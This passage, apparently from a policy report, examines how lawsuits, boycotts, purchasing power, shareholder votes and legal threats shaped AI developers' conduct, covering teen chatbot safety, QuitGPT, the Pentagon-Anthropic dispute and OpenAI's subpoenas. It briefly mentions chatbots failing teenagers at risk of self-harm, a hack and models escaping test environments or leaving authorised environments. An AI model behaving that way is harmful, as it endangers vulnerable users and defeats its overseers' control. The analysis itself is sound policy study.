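| Meta | No romantic or sexual chats with children | Chatbots steer teenagers away from romance and self-harm | 15 days after the leak, 4 after the attorneys general's letter |
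| OpenAI | Parental consent and controls | Parents can link accounts, set hours and receive some alerts | 34 days after the Raines sued |
| OpenAI | Mandatory age verification | Software estimates age and restricts likely minors | Announced on the day of the Senate hearing; introduced four months later |
| Character.AI | No companion chatbots for minors | No open-ended chat for under-18s | A day after the Senate bill, but a year after Garcia sued |

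In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

The Raines also asked the court to require ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically and to order quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI's early changes included neither. The company gave parents tools they could see and use, but continued to judge for itself whether its safeguards worked.

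Outside tests soon found gaps. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post bypassed OpenAI's parental controls in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction should help, since it also covers accounts that no parent has linked, but outsiders can't easily measure its accuracy without knowing users' real ages. In November Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and two other chatbots still missed warning signs in long conversations, though they handled explicit mentions of suicide better in short ones. Character.AI's ban also depends on age checks, so a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult can still chat. It is unclear how many do.

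### Settlements, a bankruptcy and new lawsuits

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms are not public. By late October, courts had dismissed several of the cases, and Moen notes that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The companies had changed their products, and in some cases paid families, because of the risk that a jury would rule against them.

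On 12 October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits clearly hurt the company, but it had also lost its founders to Google and turned away some of its most devoted users.

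Other companies could draw opposite lessons from this. Families' lawsuits can evidently do serious damage, which makes future threats more credible. But Character.AI had made the largest concession of the three companies and still went bankrupt, so an executive might conclude that conceding doesn't help much. A buyer could also reverse the ban, since no law requires it.

In January 2026, a California judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33. The cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that if it is a service, as OpenAI argues, strict product liability would not apply and families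 would have a harder case to prove.

States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. In August, Meta had agreed to a $17 billion settlement with states over teenagers' use of social media, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That case wasn't about chatbots, but it showed AI companies how much states might win.

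### The California ballot measure

Common Sense Media had also sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met certain safety requirements. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 but signed a milder one.

A week later, Common Sense Media filed much of the same text as a ballot measure, which voters could pass without the governor's approval (MultiState, *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*). OpenAI responded with a competing measure. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, and that under both proposals, the measure with more votes would prevail. A weak measure could therefore have cancelled a strong one if its reassuring title attracted more votes.

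On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It would have required companies to check users' ages and give parents more control, and banned them from targeting advertising at children or simulating romance with them. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to a report carried by MEXC. In return, Common Sense Media gave up a clause that would have let families sue large AI companies.

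Other child-safety groups objected, and in March a coalition wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the protections were too narrow and the measure would limit families' ability to sue. It also objected to letting a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for. Critics pointed out that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. If the protections had proved too weak, OpenAI would have needed the support of only about a third of one chamber to block stronger ones.

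Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, and the issue went back to the legislature. Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote what became SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom about it in the last week of August, according to a Politico story cited in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). OpenAI eventually supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September with Maria Raine present.

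The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies could face legal liability if they fail to act. Novak adds that the bill requires independent audits, which the Raines had sought from OpenAI a year earlier.

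The critics seem to have done better by rejecting the deal, at least on liability. The episode resembles the model by Baron, Neale and Rao in which a company offers a cooperative group more because it fears a confrontational one. OpenAI made its offer to Common Sense Media when it faced a hostile ballot measure and a growing number of lawsuits. The model doesn't include confrontational groups attacking the bargain itself, as they did here. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted Adam's Law if it hadn't already agreed to many similar rules in January.

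### Why the concessions came quickly

Identifiable victims help explain the speed of companies' first announcements better than the extent of their later concessions. People respond more strongly to a named, photographed child than to a forecast of catastrophe, and Garcia and Matthew Raine could tell senators what had happened to their families. But Meta changed its rules after a leak about what its chatbots were allowed to say, before any lawsuit over a named child had forced it to, and Character.AI took a year after Garcia's lawsuit to end open-ended chat for minors.

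Legal liability explains more of the companies' response. A parent can claim damages for a child's death, whereas someone who fears a future disaster usually has no injury to bring to court. Lawsuits are also a more credible threat than most, because injury lawyers usually work for a share of any award and so have a reason to continue when an activist group might back down. Character.AI banned chat for minors five months after the ruling against it. OpenAI, however, promised parental controls before any judge had considered the Raines' claims, so the prospect of liability or the publicity was enough.

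Support from both parties made it harder for companies to wait for a friendlier government. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans, and the other is a Democrat. When President Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, he proposed exempting those that protect children. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 despite broad support, but he promised to return to the issue the next year, so the support seems to have helped mainly by keeping the issue under consideration.

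The concessions also applied only to minors, who Character.AI said made up less than 10 percent of its users. Suppose teenagers account for 5 percent of a developer's $20 billion in yearly revenue. Even banning them would cost the developer $1 billion a year, a fifth of what a one-month delay cost in the earlier example of a close race, and parental controls would cost far less. None of these changes would stop the developer from training a more powerful model.

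Cost can't be the whole explanation, though, because Character.AI probably had the most to lose from turning teenagers away, yet restricted their access the most. It was also the company that lawsuits could most easily destroy. OpenAI had more money and a more varied business, and chose cheaper measures. It did retire GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the coordinated lawsuits, for both adults and minors in February 2026, but it said that hardly anyone still used the model by then.

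An example from outside child safety supports the idea that real incidents matter more than the age of the victims. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. In August 2026, weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, which killed nobody but meant the danger was no longer hypothetical, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

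### A base for wider demands, or a cheaper settlement

Some of the same groups now work on both harm to children and harm from advanced AI. Heat Initiative, which helped test Character.AI, is one of the four nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 over advanced AI. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for children's online safety and supported New York's RAISE Act. In April 2026 it joined 13 other groups, some concerned with children and others with AI safety, in asking members of Congress to disavow support from the industry's political committees.

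The legal work also extends beyond child safety. The states' October lawsuits are mostly about children and misleading claims, but they also cite the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa's includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. A campaign against catastrophic risk would have struggled to get nine states into court so quickly. If the cases reach discovery, they may uncover documents about how OpenAI tests its models in general.

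Some evidence also supports the less hopeful view. OpenAI fought a demanding child-safety bill, then worked to shape a milder one. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes OpenAI's part in the final law as a new approach to state policy. A company that helps write a popular law gains goodwill with legislators, which it can use to resist rules on the models it trains. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is evidence that it has not used goodwill this way, though the request followed an embarrassing hack.

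Child-safety groups help other campaigners more by winning independent audits than by winning parental controls. Audits train people to inspect AI developers and accustom developers to letting them in, while a parental control can satisfy the public without teaching anyone how to oversee a developer. But an audit of how a chatbot treats teenagers won't show whether the next model can escape its test environment, so AI safety groups would have to win that inspection separately.

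## Pressure through consumers, business customers, governments and investors

Most people who worry about advanced AI can't sue over it as the families of chatbot users did, but some help fund it as subscribers, business customers, government buyers or shareholders, and can threaten to take their money elsewhere. In 2026 these groups seldom made such threats to win better safeguards, and the Pentagon made one to get rid of restrictions.

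### The QuitGPT boycott

People can easily switch chatbots, and many already use several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, who used an average of 2.8 chatbots each. By Egorov and Harstad's reasoning, a boycott should be easy to join in such a market.

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Its organisers were angry that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) puts the gift at $25 million.

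The organisers set out their demands in Psst.org's interview *Raving Against the Machine*. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees. They also wanted OpenAI to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would end the boycott only after verifying that OpenAI had met these demands. None of the demands concerned how OpenAI tests its models or when it should hold one back.

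The boycott began to grow quickly at the end of February, when talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed and OpenAI agreed within hours to supply AI for classified military systems. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that on 2 March the organisers claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. They later claimed 2.5 million, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that the campaign had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations.

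The last figure is the most useful, though Psst.org did not verify it. ChatGPT had roughly 50 million paying subscribers, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so 200,000 cancellations would be 0.4 percent of the total. If each subscriber had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year, about 0.25 percent of its revenue. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but nobody could have observed such a fall because OpenAI's shares don't trade on any exchange.

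### What the app data show

The market research firm Sensor Tower measured the reaction independently. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

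The effect on actual use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent that Saturday, but part of this was probably the usual weekend dip. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2 percent. By Monday, ChatGPT's worldwide daily use was rising again. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. Bonifield (2026) reports that they were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April. These figures exaggerate the effect, because ChatGPT also had more users. In April it had 78 percent more monthly users than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up only about 30 percent. A similar calculation for March suggests that uninstalls per user were two to three times the previous year's level.

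Claude kept much of what it gained. Its share of the US chatbot app market rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Claude's share of the website visits that chatbots generate more than doubled in March and slipped slightly in April, TechRadar (2026) reports.

The boycott doesn't explain all of this. Apptopia finds that half of casual AI users stop using these apps in any given month, and Claude may have attracted people simply because it was good. Before the boycott started, OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026).

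The figures also do not suggest that consumers reward safety policies. Anthropic's downloads surged only days after it dropped its pause commitment on 24 February. New users were responding to a widely reported dispute over weapons and surveillance, and few of them probably knew that the safety framework had changed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days. In a 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said new wording ruled out using its tools for domestic surveillance of people in the United States, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Sam Altman admitted the original deal had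 looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI acted so quickly that it was probably responding to the backlash, but the boycott was only part of that backlash. The press and OpenAI's own staff were also critical, and Anthropic was winning customers by refusing similar terms. The Intercept (2026) questioned whether the new language would stop domestic spying, and the concession was hard to verify because outsiders can't see how the military uses a model on classified systems.

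The boycott's other main demand seemed to have no effect until the autumn. Brockman and his wife had promised a total of $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 30 September that Brockman would not complete the donations. By then the couple had given about half of the money, based on Everything-PR's figure of $25 million.

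Yildirim attributes the reversal to an intense backlash without singling out QuitGPT. Many others had attacked the committee, including the 14 child-safety and AI groups that asked members of Congress in April to disavow such money. If the boycott contributed, the reversal may be the most it achieved for AI safety, because the money would have gone to defeating politicians who wanted to regulate developers.

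In September the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a boycott over safety. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading developers admit to doing something dangerous and have no serious plan to deal with it. People who quit ChatGPT in March could switch to Claude, but joining this boycott means giving up generative AI altogether, which is a much bigger sacrifice. Developers also have less reason to compete for boycotters who would not buy from any of them.

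### Business customers

A business can make safety a condition of buying AI products. It might ask developers to fill in a questionnaire before it chooses one, or insist on safety terms in the contract. A hospital group buying AI agents, for example, could require the developer to report within 72 hours if a model leaves its authorised environment, and reserve the right to cancel if the developer weakens its safety framework. An insurer could refuse to cover losses that an agent causes unless an outside auditor has examined the developer's controls.

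There is very little public evidence that pressure from consumers, business customers, governments or investors has influenced a developer's safety policy. The closest example is a petition at the University of Edinburgh. QuitGPT's organisers say that one person there collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year. They don't say that the university agreed, and the petition grew out of a boycott over donations and military work. Cancelling the contract would have cost OpenAI about 0.005 percent of its revenue.

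Contracts are usually confidential, so some buyers may have won safety terms privately. But a buyer mostly has reason to ask about risks to itself, such as whether the developer will leak its data or train on it. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the harm falls on people who are not party to the contract. Buyers that run AI agents on their own computers have interests closer to the public's, because an agent that breaks its limits may damage the buyer first. The Hugging Face hack may therefore give businesses more reason to ask about loss of control than any safety index does.

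### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can use their purchasing power to demand weaker restrictions as well as stronger ones. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

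When the talks failed, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, so it threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as its government contract.

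The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

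According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In the Paris Call, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to be able to shut down models under their control. A military customer may see that ability as a threat, since a supplier could switch off a system during an operation. Developers have a reason to give up such control if buyers punish them for keeping it.

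On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

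Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms, and could afford to do so. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so the contract was worth about 5 percent of that surplus. Refusing also brought it customers, and accepting might have led staff to leave. A smaller developer that depended on military work would have found it much harder to refuse.

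After Anthropic refused, OpenAI took the work, so the military still got advanced AI. But the Pentagon then accepted OpenAI's wording on domestic surveillance, one of the two subjects on which it had failed to agree with Anthropic. The wording may have been weaker than Anthropic wanted, or the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limit. In either case, public criticism of OpenAI seems to have secured part of what Anthropic had asked for.

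Governments also attach safety conditions to their purchases. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, to monitor it afterwards, and to stop using systems that don't meet the requirements. A developer that wants to sell to these agencies has to help them comply. But these conditions only govern how an agency uses a model, and would not stop a developer from training a dangerous one or selling it to somebody else. A government could go further, for example by buying only from developers that had met the Joint Commitment's deadlines, which would give developers a financial reason to keep a voluntary promise.

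### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders in a listed US company can put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting if they meet modest ownership requirements. In most proposals on AI, they ask the company for a report. The votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, though it may not want to annoy its largest investors.

| Company | Year | Request | Votes in favour |
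|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 2026 | Report on how it oversees the use of data in AI | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Give a board committee formal responsibility for AI | 3.7% |
| Meta | 2026 | Report on how it oversees the use of data in AI | About 10% |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Report on how it obtains data for AI | About 36% |
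| Amazon | 2025 | Closer scrutiny of its AI practices | Rejected |

Shareholder support doesn't seem to be growing. An earlier version of the data proposal at Alphabet won 12.37 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Barchart reports that Meta's shareholders defeated all ten outside proposals in 2026, and GeekWire reports that Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight in 2025.

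These results understate support among shareholders other than the founders. Alphabet's founders hold about 52 percent of the company's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of Meta's, because their shares carry extra votes. If the founders voted against the data proposals, about a quarter of the other votes at each company were in favour. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31 percent overall, or nearly two-thirds of the other votes if the founders opposed it. But even if every other shareholder backed a safety proposal at Alphabet, the founders could defeat it.

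No founder has such control at Microsoft or Amazon, so most of their investors evidently weren't persuaded either. Some may have thought the companies already disclosed enough. The 2026 results also warrant some caution because the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Zepralka, Perry and Walsh (2026) warn in *The 2026 Proxy Season* that such an unusual year is a poor guide to future ones.

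None of the requests in the table would make a company hold back a dangerous model. The closest to a safety demand was the request for formal board oversight at Alphabet. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reports its supporters' argument that Microsoft, Cisco and other companies had already given a board committee this responsibility. Shareholders voted it down, and it won the least support of Alphabet's three AI proposals in the table. Soon afterwards, in September, Google made a similar promise to the White House by signing the Joint Commitment, which provides for an independent board committee to oversee safety controls.

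### Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its investors press it mainly by deciding whether to invest more and on what terms. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush to list its shares (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December, it had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also lowered the amount it was trying to raise from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

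OpenAI's target valuation fell by at least $150 billion, a hundred times the loss that QuitGPT claimed to have caused. Safety concerns may have contributed to the cut, since OpenAI faced lawsuits from several states and an FTC inquiry. But investors could just as easily have doubted that the company would grow fast enough to pay for its computing, and no one has reported that they asked for safer conduct as a condition of investing.

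Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Nolan notes that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

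Campaigners can quote these warnings, but investors bought the shares, and the price rose on the first day. Those investors may still have taken the warnings seriously. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by holding a different company's shares, so share prices may be a very poor measure of the risk of extinction. Prices should respond more to smaller disasters that would leave Anthropic facing lawsuits or a ban while other companies carried on.

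Even shareholders who wanted Anthropic to be safer would have trouble making it so. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Outside investors may have more influence in future, because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and the cash it held before the listing plus the money it raised then total about $212 billion. Sales will cover some of the difference, but if Anthropic has to borrow or sell more shares, lenders and investors could insist on conditions such as an outside audit.

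The listing also gives Anthropic a daily share price, so researchers will be able to run event studies of campaigns against it, though they may struggle to detect an effect. A fall of 0.46 percent, the average in King's study of boycotts, would take about $9 billion off a company worth $2 trillion but could still be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

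## Legal and reputational risks for campaigners

Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription in protest risks very little, but the target of a campaign can sue the groups that organise it, demand their documents or try to discredit them. In Baron and Diermeier's model, these risks raise β, the activist's cost of inflicting harm, and an activist with a higher β has to demand less.

### What a company can sue for

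In the United States, a targeted company has three main legal claims to choose from.

| Claim | What the company must prove | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The group told others something false and factual about the company, was at fault, and harmed its reputation | A report says a developer skipped a safety test that it actually ran |
| Interference with a contract | The group knew about a contract and deliberately disrupted it in an improper way, and the company lost money | A group uses a claim it knows is false to make a university cancel its AI contract |
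| Racketeering | People ran an organisation through a pattern of certain crimes, such as fraud or extortion, and this injured the company's business | A developer says a group's fundraising emails were a series of frauds |

How much fault a company must prove in a defamation case depends on how prominent it is. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth, whether or not they felt any ill will. Courts would probably treat a leading AI developer as a public figure in a dispute over safety, but a little-known start-up might have to prove only carelessness.

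Opinions are also safe if they don't imply false facts. A disagreement about how to read a company's framework, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, would be a weak basis for a defamation case.

States define improper interference differently, but giving a customer truthful information generally doesn't qualify. Campaigners take a bigger risk when they ask employees for confidential documents, because they may be encouraging those employees to break their contracts. SB 53's protection for employees doesn't cover every leak to an advocacy group.

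A company can sue campaigners under RICO, the racketeering law Congress passed in 1970 to fight organised crime. If it wins, it gets three times its losses plus its legal fees. The meat company Smithfield Foods sued a union under RICO in 2007 over its corporate pressure campaign. They settled the next year, when the union agreed to end its campaign and the company agreed to a vote on union membership. A 2003 Supreme Court ruling makes it harder to argue that a protest is extortion merely because it costs a company money. The Court ruled that anti-abortion protesters who disrupted clinics had not committed extortion, because they had not obtained the clinics' property.

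### Protection for boycotts and critics

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to win racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state judge ordered the boycotters to pay about $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent boycott even though its organisers meant to cost the merchants money. The merchants could recover only the losses that violence or threats had caused. Belonging to the group didn't make a person liable unless the group had unlawful aims and the person intended to further them.

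QuitGPT made demands about political donations and surveillance, so it looks much like the kind of boycott the court protected. But the ruling doesn't protect defamation or trespass, and a boycott that competitors organise for their own profit may break antitrust law. That gives a developer a legal reason, as well as a public relations one, to investigate whether a rival is behind a campaign.

Even a weak lawsuit can exhaust a small group's resources. Opponents of such suits call them SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), and most U.S. states now have laws against them. In California, a critic who is sued over speech on a public issue can ask the judge to dismiss the case early. The company must show that it has a realistic chance of winning. Demands for documents usually stop while the judge decides, and a critic who wins dismissal recovers legal fees.

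Anti-SLAPP laws help campaigners, but cases can still take years. The logging company Resolute sued Greenpeace in 2016 for racketeering and defamation. A federal judge in California dismissed most of the case and ordered Resolute to pay more than $800,000 in legal fees, but the last claims survived until 2023. The United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply state anti-SLAPP laws.

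English law is more favourable to companies that sue for defamation. The campaigner usually has to prove that the statement was true, and the company doesn't have to prove actual malice. Since 2013 a company has had to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss. Campaigners can also defend honest opinions, and statements they reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish. The loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. These rules matter to PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind in London of breaking its promises. But suing can backfire in England too. In 1997 McDonald's won £60,000, later cut to £40,000, from two London activists, after a trial that took more than 300 days and made their leaflet famous.

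### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, which developed the Dakota Access oil pipeline, blamed Greenpeace for the protests against it in 2016 and 2017. After a federal court dismissed its racketeering suit, the company sued three Greenpeace organisations in a North Dakota court in 2019. The Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International* notes that the state doesn't recognise anti-SLAPP actions.

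In March 2025 a jury ordered the three organisations to pay about $667 million for defamation, trespass, interference with business and other wrongs. That October Judge James Gion reduced the sum to $345 million. He found no evidence that the pipeline's developers held any interest in the land they said protesters had trespassed on. He also removed a duplicate defamation claim and disallowed all punitive damages for defamation.

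News From The States reports that Gion made the judgment final in February 2026 and added 11 percent interest from the date of the verdict. The interest comes to about $38 million a year.

Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that many local people had bad memories of the protests or depended on the energy industry, and that the jury had heard inaccurate evidence. Gion refused on 2 November 2026, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). He pointed out that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and left Greenpeace's claims that he had made legal errors to the appeal. Energy Transfer said the order confirmed that Greenpeace was responsible for the harm. Greenpeace (2026) calls the case a SLAPP and is appealing to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

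Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under European rules against SLAPPs. Drugmand (2026), in *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*, reported progress in June. But in August, after a decision by the North Dakota Supreme Court, Judge Gion ordered the organisation to drop any claim that the North Dakota case had no legal basis. It may still sue over the failed racketeering case.

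The size of the judgment is a poor guide to the risk of publishing a critical report on an AI developer. Much of the case concerned events at a large physical protest, and the jury held Greenpeace liable partly for helping other people break the law. A group that trained or funded people to block a data centre would face a similar risk, while one that compared a developer's framework with its releases would mainly risk a defamation claim. If the developer sued in California, the group could use an anti-SLAPP law.

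### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also burden critics without suing them. If it is already in a lawsuit with someone else, it can subpoena critics for documents or testimony. Anti-SLAPP laws are little help because they are designed to dispose of lawsuits, not subpoenas. Critics can object to a subpoena, but they usually need a lawyer to do so.

In 2025, while defending its restructuring against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. Most of the nonprofits had opposed the restructuring.

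OpenAI asked The Midas Project for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston also received a subpoena in his own name. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that complying would have exposed confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said in a later interview, quoted by Futurism, that the company also wanted to know about every congressional office the group had spoken to.

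Encode received nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15* on his blog, thezvi. Several concerned ties to Musk or Meta, and one asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Another of the seven groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer similar questions about two earlier California bills.

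Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. The Midas Project had not, but Kwon said it had campaigned for the same outcome. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told The San Francisco Standard that the groups' backers might own stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. One piece of evidence was that the chair of another group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, had named the company after the street's former name.

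The groups denied any link to Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents about Musk didn't exist and refused to hand over private communications about SB 53. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded his group. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, who was suing it and had tried to buy its assets, but its requests for complete donor lists and everything about a bill were much broader. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard and that lawyers then negotiate a narrower list. That may be true, but a group with three employees has to pay a lawyer to negotiate or find one who will work for free.

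In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's possible role, saying they must wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The scope of what OpenAI was seeking had troubled the judge. No ruling has been reported on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

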